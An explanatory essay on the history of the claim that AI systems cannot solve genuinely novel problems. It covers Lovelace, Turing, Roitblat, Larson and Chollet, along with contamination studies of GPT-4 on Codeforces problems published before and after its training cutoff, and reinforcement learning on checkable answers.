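# The claim that AI systems cannot solve genuinely novel problems: its history and the evidence against it

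## What the claim says and what would count against it

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot solve genuinely novel problems holds, in its broad form, that AI systems can solve only problems of types already represented in their training data or design. On this view, a chess program can play chess because its designers described the board and the moves in advance, and a chatbot can answer a tax question because it learned from text containing many similar questions. The claim implies that neither could solve a kind of problem that its design or training had not prepared it for.

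The idea goes back to the 1840s. Its modern form dates from the early 2020s, when several books argued for it. TechTalks' 2021 article *Why AI can't solve unknown problems* discussed one of them, *Algorithms Are Not Enough* by the data scientist Herbert Roitblat. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, restated the claim as a formal boundary that language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, cannot cross.

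### Four readings of "novel"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "novel", which people use in at least four ways.

| Reading | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | A problem the solver has not met before, of a known type and with a known method of solution | Adding up a shopping bill that nobody has added up before |
| New type | A problem whose rules or required method have no close precedent in the system's training | Joining an unfamiliar board game without a rulebook and working out the rules from how the others play |
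| Open problem | A problem that nobody has solved, so that there is no solution to memorise | Finding out why a cellar floods every spring after every plumber in town has given up |
| New concept | An object, method or theory that did not exist before and that others can then use | Inventing the postcode, which insurers and delivery firms later used for purposes of their own |

Under the broad claim, machines can solve new instances of a familiar type of problem, as a pocket calculator does, but not new types. Open problems are harder to classify, because "open" describes what people know and implies little about the method required. The cellar may flood because of a blocked drain that nobody thought to check, and then an ordinary repair will fix it. So a machine that solves an open problem has certainly not recited a memorised answer, but someone still has to read the solution and check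 whether its method had a close precedent. Conversely, a children's game that is trivial for a child can be a new type of problem for a machine.

New concepts take longest to judge. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes discovering a concept from solving an open problem, and says that a new concept should either help to solve open problems or open up new directions, so that people keep using it. Nobody can check that on the day of the discovery, so the paper suggests tracking citations to see how much humans later use a concept that an AI system found.

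### Lovelace's note and Turing's reply

In August 1840 the English inventor Charles Babbage lectured in Turin on his Analytical Engine, a design for a general-purpose mechanical computer controlled by punched cards. Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account of the lectures in French in 1842. Ada Lovelace translated it in 1843 and added long notes. In one note she warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

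Lovelace thought the engine could do more than this famous line suggests. She explained that it could solve a formula nobody had worked out beforehand, as long as people knew the series of operations to go through. Her example was the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions in which each number follows from the earlier ones. Twenty-five operation cards, used repeatedly, would compute as many as anyone wanted. In present terms, the engine could handle unlimited new instances, but people had to supply the type of problem and the method. Her position differs from the broad claim only in leaving out training data.

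The British mathematician Alan Turing answered Lovelace in 1950. He agreed that she had no reason to credit the machines of her day with originality, but he thought it did not follow that no machine could have it. He then took up two variants of the objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of what they had been taught. The second was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", largely because he had not worked out carefully enough what to expect. He wrote that people tend to assume, wrongly, that a mind which has a fact also has all of its consequences.

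Turing's reply about surprise is better known than his remark about teaching, but it is weaker. Any long calculation can surprise someone who has not done it, so Lovelace's engine would have surprised people without originating anything in her sense. Turing expected critics to attribute the surprise to a creative act in his own mind, and he answered only that this would be equally true if a person or a book had surprised him. The remark about teaching implies that if a machine's work does not count as original because it grew out of what the machine learned, the same rule has to apply to people, who also learned most of what they use.

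Turing also proposed a way around the objection, which was to build something like a child's mind and teach it, rather than write out an adult mind's abilities as a program. The teacher would often know little about what was happening inside the machine, so "whatever we know how to order it to perform" would no longer describe it very well.

### How present systems learn

In outline, engineers now build AI this way. They write few explicit rules. They show a program a large number of examples, its training data, while an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit. A language model learns in this manner from text, and its basic task is to predict what comes next. It computes the probability of a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive pieces:

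P(the cat sat) = P(the) × P(cat | the) × P(sat | the cat)

The vertical bar means "given". As Kimuya and colleagues explain, training adjusts the model's numbers, possibly hundreds of billions of them, to give a high probability to the words that came next in the training text. To write, the model chooses a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The training data stops at a certain date, called the training cutoff, but a model with a search tool can look up later material.

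A system with this background may do well on a test simply because it has read the answers. This can happen through contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in the training data. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests how much recognition can contribute. Researchers showed a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival scientific explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether, and asked which one was the reinterpretation. The model chose correctly 87% of the time with the real names in place, but only 48% of the time when every name was replaced by an arbitrary label, where guessing would give 50%. Only relativity stayed at 100%, because its characteristic square-root formula identifies it under any label.

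This result comes from one fairly small model and five episodes. Two of the five were controls that the researchers had constructed themselves, and accuracy fell on those too, from 83% to 25%, although there was presumably no history for the model to remember. Some of the drop must therefore come from losing the meaning that ordinary names carry, rather than from losing a remembered answer.

Language models are no longer trained only to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and learns to favour the actions that earn more reward. The Star's *Does AI create new ideas, or just repeat old ones?*, a New York Times story from January 2026, dates its use on leading language models to about 18 months earlier. This produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length, sometimes for hours, before answering. It matters for the broad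 claim because the reward depends on whether the answer is right, so training can strengthen a line of reasoning that appears nowhere in the training data. The model still starts from what it learned from text.

A model also rarely works alone. The software around it, called a harness, stores its notes, passes it observations and carries out its actions. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes a typical loop: the system formalises an idea, writes code, runs an experiment, records the result, and updates a report and a to-do list before repeating the process. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), Google DeepMind compared two systems built on the same underlying model. Its research agent Aletheia had solved 13 problems from a well-known mathematical collection. The plainer Deep Think system solved 8 of those 13 while using about twice as much computing per problem. The comparison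 favours Aletheia because the researchers chose problems it had already solved. Even so, it shows that whether a model can solve a problem is a separate question from whether a system built on it can.

Proof assistants are programs that check mathematical arguments. The most important one here is Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Lean establishes only whether a proof is correct. As *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes, novelty and explanatory significance still need expert judgement. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) argues that a theorem can't be counted as new just because it is missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics. That test would count as new both trivial statements that any automated tool could prove and theorems that mathematicians published long ago but never translated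 into Lean.

### What would refute the claim

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes the contrast he drew between Einstein's general relativity and psychoanalysis. General relativity made a definite prediction about how far the sun would shift the apparent positions of stars, and astronomers could have found it wrong when they checked it during the eclipse of 1919. Psychoanalysis, Popper argued, could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who risks his life to save one, so neither man's behavior could count against it.

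The broad claim is falsifiable in principle, since it says no machine can solve a new type of problem. In practice, testers have to decide before they see the result what counts as new, how to keep the answer out of the training data, and which outcome would refute the claim.

Defining what counts as new is the hardest of these, but Kimuya and colleagues give explicit criteria. They place a task beyond their "Novelty Horizon" if it requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data (roughly, the region one can reach by blending training examples), causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not encode, or information from after the cutoff. They tested this by having a language model generate readings for an unusual electrical circuit and comparing them with laboratory measurements. The generated readings were far too clean, departing from Ohm's law, which relates voltage,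 current and resistance, by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, compared with about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms in the laboratory. When given the full experimental procedure, the model produced data entirely in the wrong voltage range.

That failure is evidence for the sceptics. But inventing realistic measurements is an odd test of problem solving, and a physicist without the apparatus would struggle with it too. The condition about causal reasoning has a more serious flaw, because nobody can check beforehand which reasoning a model's correlations encode. If the model succeeds, a defender of the horizon can conclude that its correlations must have encoded the required reasoning after all.

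DeepMind's *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* grades results on a scale from 0 (negligible novelty) through minor novelty and publishable work to 3 (a major advance of the kind that appears in the top five mathematics journals) and 4 (a landmark of generational importance). A separate axis records whether the work was mainly human, a collaboration, or essentially autonomous. When DeepMind published the scale in early 2026, it knew of no autonomous result close to level 3, but that assessment was out of date later the same year. Experts can apply the scale without knowing how a machine works, but it mostly measures importance, and an important theorem can have a familiar kind of proof.

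The usual way to keep the answer out of the training data is to choose problems that appeared after the model's cutoff. *InquiTree* (2026) treats papers published after the cutoff as a stand-in for novelty. It found that AI agents did worse on these later papers, and took this as evidence against accepting current models as autonomous scientists. The drop suggests that familiarity helps. But a recent paper may pose a familiar type of problem, so its date shows only that the model hasn't seen it. The study also had to estimate the cutoff for some models.

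A training cutoff date can also fail to keep later work out of a model's training data. For *IdeaScientist* (2026), researchers checked whether five models had already seen ten later papers by giving each model the titles and asking it to describe the contents. They still warned that their results do not prove that every model was unaware of every paper. A more drastic remedy is to train a model only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one such model and a way to detect leaks, which is to ask the model about 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and treat correct answers about events after its cutoff as a sign that later text got in. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* raises the possibility of training a model on all the mathematics known up to some date and comparing its discoveries with what people found next. Using unpublished or open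 problems is simpler, because they have no published solution to leak.

The word "only" makes the broad claim universal, like the claim that all swans are white. One clean success on a new type of problem would refute it, but no number of failures could prove it. It is hard to show that a success is clean, because a test of a theory always relies on side assumptions, and when a prediction fails, a defender can blame one of them instead of the theory. Here the side assumptions are that the solution is correct, that none of it had leaked to the system, and that no person supplied the decisive idea. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* acknowledges that until the last assumption is secure, a sceptic can say that humans made the discovery using AI as a tool.

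### When the meaning of "novel" moves

Suppose a system solves a contest problem written after its training cutoff, and a sceptic replies that it was only a new instance of a familiar kind of problem. The system then solves a puzzle with unfamiliar rules, and the sceptic says that similar puzzles must have been in its training data. When it settles an open problem, the sceptic says that it used known methods, or that it merely recombined known ideas, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) would class as combinational creativity. Any of these replies may be correct. They become a problem when the sceptic offers them only after each success, without committing to any prediction about the next case.

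The Star's account of an AI solution to a previously unsolved problem in January 2026 includes both kinds of reply. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, observed that the solution relied on widely known methods. That is a fair point under the broad claim, and other experts can check it against the literature. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester was impressed but had seen no evidence that AI could generate ideas that humans couldn't. No human mathematician could meet that standard either, if it is taken literally.

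Some definitions make the claim impossible to test. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) discusses, and rejects, the view that creativity requires conscious intention. Someone who holds that view and believes machines have no conscious intentions can deny that an AI system is creative, whatever it produces. The position may be defensible as philosophy, but it predicts nothing about which problems a machine will solve.

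Changing a definition after a counterexample can be legitimate even when it looks like an evasion, and mathematics supplies the standard case. Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, states that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always two. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The formula fails for a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside, which has two full sets of each, so 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One response is to say that the hollow cube was never a proper polyhedron. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called this move "monster-barring", which Weisstein, in *Monster-Barring*, defines as refining a hypothesis to rule out nasty counterexamples. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that the solids that fit the formula turned out to be a class worth singling out, because they are the ones that could be moulded into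 a sphere if they were made of rubber.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Lakatos considered revisions to a theory good if each new version predicted something new and some of those predictions came true. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where that planet had to be, and observers found Neptune in 1846. Popper and Lakatos both contrasted this with Marxists whose forecasts of revolution failed, and who explained each failure after the fact but made no new forecasts.

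Sceptics about AI can also make testable claims. One is the revised claim that AI systems solve open problems only where existing techniques suffice. If it is true, specialists who read the next AI proof will be able to trace each main step to earlier work, and problems that need a new technique will stay unsolved until a person supplies one.

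## The arguments of Roitblat, Larson and Chollet

The modern case for the claim comes mainly from Roitblat, the computer scientist Erik Larson, and François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras. They disagree about what the obstacle is. Roitblat thinks that people have to set up every problem before a machine can work on it. Larson thinks that machines cannot guess at explanations, and Chollet thinks that language models look up solutions instead of building them.

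### Roitblat: people structure the problem

Roitblat's argument has four steps:

1. Every machine learning system needs a representation of its problem, a measure of success and a rule for updating itself.
2. People supply all three.
3. A machine therefore only searches a space that people have already structured.
4. So it cannot solve a problem that nobody has structured for it.

The designers of a program that forecasts rain decide that it will take in humidity and temperature and output a probability of rain. They also decide how to score a wrong forecast and how the program should adjust its numbers after one. The program only has to find the numbers that score best. If rain in that region depends mostly on wind, the program will never learn this, because the designers didn't include wind as an input.

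More elaborate systems need similar help. TechTalks gives the example of OpenAI Five, which mastered the online game Dota 2 by trial and error after its designers simplified the rules, for instance by cutting the number of playable characters. Engineers often say that deep neural networks, the many-layered networks behind current AI, learn their own representations. Roitblat called this incorrect because the structure of a network determines which representations it can derive. That is true, but the structure only sets the range of possible representations, and its designers should not be credited with the ones the network learns.

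The weakest step in Roitblat's argument is the inference from "people supplied a representation" to "people structured this problem". For the rain program, the two are the same. A language model's representation is text, cut into pieces and turned into numbers. Its designers chose that representation once, with no particular problem in mind, and text can express almost any problem that one person can explain to another. Someone can therefore type in a new problem without an engineer restructuring it first. Roitblat's conclusion requires a further premise, that a model can only reproduce patterns it has already seen in text.

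Roitblat (2025) argued in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that designers have cast every problem as paraphrasing the training text, so a model succeeds where there are patterns to paraphrase and fails where there are none. He called the model's dependence on people "anthropogenic debt". He listed seventeen human contributions, including the training data, the number of network layers and the wording of the prompt, and only one contribution by the model, the adjustment of its parameters. He compared the model to a runner who drives nearly the whole marathon and walks the last few feet.

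The lists make the imbalance between human and machine look larger than it is. Most of the human entries, such as the number of layers, have no bearing on any particular problem. The machine's single entry covers training but omits the work a trained model does on a problem, which for a reasoning model can mean hours of trying and discarding approaches.

Still, people choose the problem and write the prompt, and in doing so they can help the model in ways that are easy to miss. Roitblat cites a study that compared a language model's medical diagnoses with those of physicians, some of whom could consult the same model. The researchers had spent many rounds refining the prompt they gave the model on its own, while the physicians wrote theirs in a few minutes, so in his view the study compared prompts.

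His clearest prediction concerns insight problems, which can be solved only by finding a new way of looking at them. A checkerboard has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes, each the size of two squares, will cover it. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off, 62 squares remain, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover them. Trying arrangements one by one would be slow, since even the full board has more than 12 million. It is quicker to notice that every domino covers one black square and one red square, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no arrangement can work. The same reasoning immediately solves the problem for larger boards, whereas trying arrangements would mean starting again on each.

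Roitblat predicted that current models can repeat such solutions when people have written about them, but can't solve insight problems that have no known answer. An AI solution to an open problem could refute this prediction if the solution depended on a new way of seeing the problem. He also conceded that a model given every published paper on tiling could probably pick out the colouring argument. This concession matters because an argument published for another purpose may also solve an open problem.

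Elsewhere in the same paper he comes close to giving up the prediction. He argues that success on a test never reveals how the system succeeded, and that inferring intelligence from a correct answer is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. He imagines people labelling in advance every puzzle that a reasoning test could contain, so that the machine merely reports their labels. The logic is valid, but if it were enough to dismiss every success, no result could count against him, including the one he had just predicted would not happen. Testers don't need a deductive proof. They can make the rival explanations implausible one at a time. Using a problem that nobody has solved, for example, rules out the possibility that people labelled the answer in advance.

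The argument holds up better for problems that nobody has yet stated clearly. Roitblat asks whether to treat climate change as a matter of protecting cities or of reducing carbon, and, if the aim is to protect cities, whether it would be better to raise Venice or to put flood barriers at the entrance to its lagoon. Framing the question is a large part of solving such problems, and a test that scores answers to ready-made questions can't measure that ability.

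None of these arguments applies to every possible machine. In 2021 Roitblat told TechTalks that AI's flaws tend to be those of its creators and that he expected them to improve over time. In 2025 he still thought general intelligence might be achievable, after discoveries that nobody can predict. In the 2021 interview he also called language models "plagiarists with a layer of abstraction". The phrase resembles "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined the same year. They used it to claim that such models string words together without reference to meaning, not to make a claim about which problems the models can solve.

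### Larson: machines cannot guess at explanations

TechTalks' *Abductive inference* introduces Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) with an example of abduction. The American scientist and philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used this term for guessing what would explain the facts. In the example, someone steps outside and finds the street wet. The sun is shining and the sidewalk is dry, so she infers that it has not rained. She sees a street-washing tanker further down the road and concludes that it washed the street.

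Peirce distinguished abduction from deduction and induction. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, describes all three as ways of combining a rule, a case and a result. Deduction infers the result from the rule and the case. For example, if washing wets streets and a tanker washed this street, then this street is wet. Induction infers the rule from many cases and results. If every street that a tanker washed was wet afterwards, we infer that washing wets streets. Abduction starts from a surprising result and infers a case or a new rule that would explain it.

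Larson's argument then runs:

1. Common sense and scientific discovery require abduction.
2. AI systems either deduce, like the older programs with hand-written rules, or induce, like those that learn from data.
3. Abduction does not reduce to deduction, to induction or to any combination of them.
4. So no system of these kinds will have common sense or make discoveries, however large it grows.

Tech Monitor illustrates the limits of induction with Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that is fed at nine every morning and concludes that it always will be. On Christmas Eve, the farmer cuts its throat instead. Larson's own example of what induction leaves out is Copernicus. Astronomers had interpreted centuries of observations on the assumption that the sun went round the earth. Larson writes that Copernicus could put the sun at the centre only by first ignoring those data or reconceptualising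 them. More data would not have helped, because the underlying model was wrong.

The example shows that nobody would have reached the new system just by extending the old tables. But the idea was not clearly outside the written record, because Aristarchus of Samos had put the sun at the centre in the third century BC. A machine that learns from text has access to old hypotheses, including rejected ones, as well as measurements.

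A reviewer for the Independent Institute condenses Larson's argument further: human-level intelligence requires abduction, nobody knows how to program abduction, and therefore computers do not have human-level intelligence. The reviewer objects that this explains why computers don't think as people do, but not why they can't, which is the claim in the book's subtitle. The reviewer also complains that Larson defines "abduction" so broadly that it covers nearly everything intelligent.

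That stretching hides a difference between two tasks. The woman in the wet street chose among causes she already knew, and a program that stores the usual causes of a symptom can do something similar. Copernicus, however, had to come up with a new rule. Larson's argument is most plausible for new rules, but common sense mostly involves familiar causes.

Even if Larson is right that abduction doesn't logically reduce to deduction or induction, it doesn't follow that a system which learned by induction can only perform inductions. Training is a separate process from what the trained system does afterwards. Evolution, for example, produced people who guess at explanations, although variation and selection involve no such guessing.

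It is harder to settle whether a long search could perform abduction. Larson told TechTalks that search would not scale into abduction without a revolution in thinking about inference. A fact has endless possible explanations, and people somehow consider only the plausible ones, so a blind search would never finish. But a language model's search need not be blind, because the model has learned from a great deal of text which explanations tend to go with which facts. It can propose a few likely ones, and a harness can run the checks. It remains unclear how well the model can judge plausibility when the explanations are unlike those in the text.

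Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, tested something close to this. They took formal systems such as the lambda calculus, a minimal language for defining functions, and altered the rules of some copies. A model had to work out from each copy's behaviour whether any rules had changed and, if so, which ones. Models often detected that a system had changed but struggled to identify how. When several changes interacted, models frequently found only some of them. Larger reasoning budgets brought only modest gains, though the researchers say this finding needs further validation.

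The pattern fits Larson's argument, since noticing an anomaly is not the same as explaining it, but it does not fit the stronger view that machines cannot abduce at all, because even the partial answers would then need some other explanation.

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, restates the argument with Einstein in place of Copernicus. When Einstein began working towards general relativity in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fitted the observations almost perfectly. The main anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune, and they explained Mercury's shift the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and Zahavy suspects that it would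 have kept Newton's theory and added Vulcan to account for Mercury's orbit.

Zahavy thinks, though, that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if it were given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915. He thinks it could also plausibly notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism conflicts with Newton's absolute time. He denies only that it could choose the new assumptions, such as Einstein's idea that acceleration mimics gravity. He believes an AI system needs a simulated physical world to experiment in before it can do that. His objection is therefore to current language models, and it is weaker than the point about prediction errors suggests, because a model that can look for contradictions can find a problem to work on even when the existing theory fits the data.

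Larson's argument has already failed one test, which uses sentences with ambiguous pronouns. In "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councillors. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators. According to a review quoted in Mind Matters' *No AI Overlords?*, Larson's book said that machines could not understand such sentences and did no better than chance on them. By 2025, Roitblat counted ten models that scored above 85% on WinoGrande, a later test of the same kind. He warned that they might be exploiting word associations, such as "feared" with councillors and "advocated" with demonstrators. That would mean the test never required abduction. If the models are not relying on such associations, they may be doing some abduction.

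If abduction cannot come from deduction and induction, that would rule out a much wider range of machines than Roitblat's argument does, including larger versions of the same systems and hybrids of learned and hand-written parts. It would not rule out a machine built on a theory of abduction that nobody has yet found. Larson told Tech Monitor that he did not know which classes of problem computers could ever solve.

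### Chollet: familiarity, not complexity

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet criticized how researchers measure AI. He argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because designers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or training data. His textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, describes a crude program that looks up the most similar past situation and copies what worked there. With nearly unlimited data, it could play video games better than any human. But if the rules changed slightly, in a way a person would adapt to at once, someone would have to rebuild the program.

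He proposed to measure intelligence as an efficiency instead. Informally:

intelligence = range of new situations handled ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Two systems with the same skill can thus differ in intelligence, if one needed a thousand games to acquire it and the other needed ten million. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that acquiring skills efficiently covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one manifestation of intelligence.

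The textbook ranks systems by how far they can generalise, that is, cope with situations they have not met:

| Level | What the system copes with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only what its programmers spelled out | A list of if-then rules |
| Local | Variations that its developers anticipated and that fill the training data | A program that recognises cats in new photographs |
| Broad | Surprises within one wide area of activity | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
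| Extreme | Situations unlike any it has met, with little or no new data | A person |

Chollet also considers whether a situation is new to a system's developers as well as to the system. If a programmer studies a type of puzzle and writes a program that solves it, the puzzles are new to the program but not to the programmer, who may have done all the thinking. Chollet therefore defined developer-aware generalisation, which treats the system and its developers as a single agent, so that a task counts as new only if neither has met it before (Mind Matters, 2025). This addresses much of Roitblat's concern. Under this definition, people may contribute as much as they like beforehand, provided they did not foresee the task.

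From here Chollet built his case against language models:

1. Handling a new situation means combining known abstractions, on the spot, into a solution that fits it.
2. A deep learning model stores a large number of small programs during training and afterwards can only retrieve them or blend neighbouring ones.
3. So a language model on its own fails at sufficiently unfamiliar problems, however simple they are.

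In a statement reproduced in *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, Chollet used the equation ax + b = c to illustrate the difference between retrieving a method and working one out. Most people memorised the method at school, which is to subtract b from both sides and then divide by a. A language model can retrieve it too. Someone who had never learned the method but knew the four operations of arithmetic could work it out, but Chollet said language models can't. He argued that even their retrieval was unreliable, citing about 70% accuracy at adding numbers. His textbook accordingly argues that success depends on how familiar a problem is, not how complex it is.

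A reader who replied to the statement asked why Chollet's two kinds of reasoning should be fundamentally different. The reader suggested that the pupil who memorises might be GPT-4, and the one who improvises just a later model. Chollet answers in the textbook that larger models had the same faults as smaller ones, because fitting a curve to data always produces those faults.

Chollet's own account of human thought, which he calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis, complicates the argument. He holds that the world looks endlessly varied but that everything in it recombines a fairly small number of basic patterns, as a kaleidoscope makes its pictures from a few glass beads. "Nothing is ever truly without precedent", he writes, and a mind that faced something with no precedent at all could not react to it. On this view, that a machine "merely recombined known ideas" is no objection to its intelligence,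 because people do the same. Larson could not accept this so easily, because he wanted a leap beyond the data.

Chollet never claimed that the limit applies to all machines. He made an exception for language models inside a search process, and in his textbook he reports that this exception was borne out. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a reasoning model that used large amounts of computing while it worked on a problem. Its results on the ARC puzzles, which Chollet had designed to resist memorisation, led him to credit it with "signs of genuine fluid intelligence". He objected to the cost, which could exceed $20,000 per puzzle, and thought the performance closer to cracking a code with a supercomputer than to nimble reasoning. Under his definition, a system that needs so many resources is less intelligent. But the broad claim is that machines cannot solve new types of problem at all,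 so even an expensive solution refutes it.

According to Fast Company Middle East, Chollet still found in 2026 that AI systems lacked the ability to combine known patterns on the fly and to learn continually, by learning one concept, reusing it at the next stage and adding another. To address this, he proposes program synthesis, an automatic search for short programs that fit a few examples, with a neural network to suggest where to look.

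The weakest premise is that a language model on its own can only retrieve. A single step of such a model, which produces a word or part of one, may well be retrieval. But each new step takes the text written so far as input, and a reasoning model may repeat this for hours. Chollet notes in the textbook that recurrent networks, which apply the same operation repeatedly, have slightly fewer limitations than networks that apply it once. A long chain of written reasoning also repeats an operation, with the text as its memory, so it is hard to separate the model "on its own" from the model in a search loop. If the thesis holds only for models that are not allowed to reason before they answer, it covers few of the systems now in use.

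"Familiarity" also needs a measure that doesn't depend on the result, or every success will count as evidence that the problem was familiar. Chollet's definition implies a fairer procedure, in which researchers fix the system's prior knowledge, write tasks its developers could not have foreseen, and only then look at the score.

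## Contest problems written after a model was trained

Chollet's definition of intelligence requires tasks that a system's developers could not have foreseen, and programming and mathematics contests regularly produce new tasks. Organisers keep the problems secret until the day of the contest and publish them afterwards, so the date each one became public is known. Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, has published problems since 2010. School students compete each year in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, and in the International Mathematical Olympiad. University teams of three enter the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC).

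Programming contests are easy to mark. A contestant submits a program, and the organisers' computer runs it on inputs that are mostly hidden. The program passes only if every output is right and it stays within the time and memory limits. At the mathematical Olympiad, contestants write proofs, and examiners give up to seven points for each of six problems, so a perfect score is 42.

### Before and after the cutoff

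Researchers can test whether a model works problems out or remembers their solutions by giving it problems published before and after its training cutoff. A model that works them out should do about as well on the later problems as on equally difficult earlier ones, while the success rate of one that remembers solutions should drop at the cutoff. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a natural experiment, in which publication dates divide the problems into two groups. Researchers don't need to see the training data, which companies often keep private.

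GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, suited the test because most of its training data ended in September 2021 and Codeforces had published many problems since then. Soon after the release, the software engineer Horace He tried it on twenty of the site's easiest problems. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If a problem's date had made no difference, the chance of all ten successes falling on the older problems would have been about 1 in 185,000.

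Roberts and colleagues ran a much larger version with GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5. They used Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles whose answer is usually a single number. They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, where programmers share their work. The count is a rough guide to how many copies of a solution a model could have read. Their statistical model had this form:

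success ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × released after the cutoff

The multiplication lets the effects of difficulty and GitHub presence differ between older and later problems. Problems that appeared more often on GitHub had higher pass rates, but only if they dated from before the cutoff.

GitHub presence predicted success only before the cutoff, which suggests that the model did not do better on widely shared problems simply because they were easier. If programmers shared standard problems more often than odd ones, and standard problems were easier for the model to solve, GitHub presence should have predicted success after the cutoff too. The inference is not airtight, because a correlation is hard to detect when a model solves very few later problems, and recent problems have had less time to spread.

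Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, measured the size of the fall. They gave GPT-4 nearly 5,000 Codeforces problems and submitted its programs to the site's judge.

| Difficulty | Solved in one attempt, up to September 2021 | Solved in one attempt, after September 2021 | Solved at least once in five attempts, up to September 2021 | Solved at least once in five attempts, after September 2021 |
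|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81% | 12% | 94% | 20% |
| Medium | 44% | 0% | 69% | 3% |
| Hard | 11% | 0% | 21% | 1% |

Most of the failures were basic. On average, about 70% of the errors were wrong answers on the first test, which usually matches the worked example printed in the problem, so GPT-4 had usually been given the correct output. The researchers tried asking for step-by-step reasoning, simplifying the problem statements and giving two smaller models extra training on programming problems, but none of these helped consistently.

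This was the best early evidence for the broad claim. Roitblat, Larson and Chollet had argued mostly from how the systems work. Here, the same model attempted the same kind of problem at the same difficulty ratings, and its success depended on when the problems were published. The results also fit Chollet's view that familiarity matters more than complexity, since GPT-4 solved 11% of the hard problems that could have been in its training data but none of the medium problems that were too recent to be included.

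GPT-4 did worse than the broad claim requires, though. The claim is compatible with machines solving new problems of familiar types, and an easy Codeforces problem is usually one of these, since it takes only a few lines of ordinary code. GPT-4 still failed nearly nine in ten of them. The experiment therefore showed that this model relied heavily on memory, but it couldn't show whether all machines must do so.

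### Training on answers that a program can check

GPT-4 learned to program mainly by imitation, which rewards a model for matching existing text. Reasoning models are also rewarded, through reinforcement learning, for solving problems whose answers a computer can check.

Training by imitation is next-word prediction applied to written solutions. It compares the model's text with the written solution and never runs the program. It therefore gives no credit for a different solution that is equally correct, and it may penalize an error that breaks the program no more than an unusual variable name.

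Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs no written solution. In one common form it works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A checker scores each attempt. For a program, it runs the tests. For a sum, it compares the final number with the right one, and for a formal proof it can use Lean.
3. The procedure subtracts the average score from each attempt's score.
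4. It raises the probability of the steps in attempts that scored above average and lowers the probability of the steps in the others.
5. It repeats this over thousands of problems, and each round starts from the changed model.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and one passes, with a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average is 1/8, so the successful attempt gets a weight of +7/8 and each failure gets −1/8. In symbols, imitation maximises the logarithm of P(written solution | problem), while reinforcement learning maximises the average reward:

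sum over all attempts of P(attempt | problem) × reward(attempt)

If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method can strengthen only what the model already does occasionally. A model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, but a 63% chance in a thousand. GPT-4 solved only 3% of unseen medium problems when given five attempts, but that was enough for this kind of training to build on.

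Because of step 5, attempts that were very rare for the original model can become common after many rounds, and then lead to others that the original model would practically never have produced. This weakens the sceptic's argument that the limit above supports the claim because the model learns only from its own outputs, which began as imitations.

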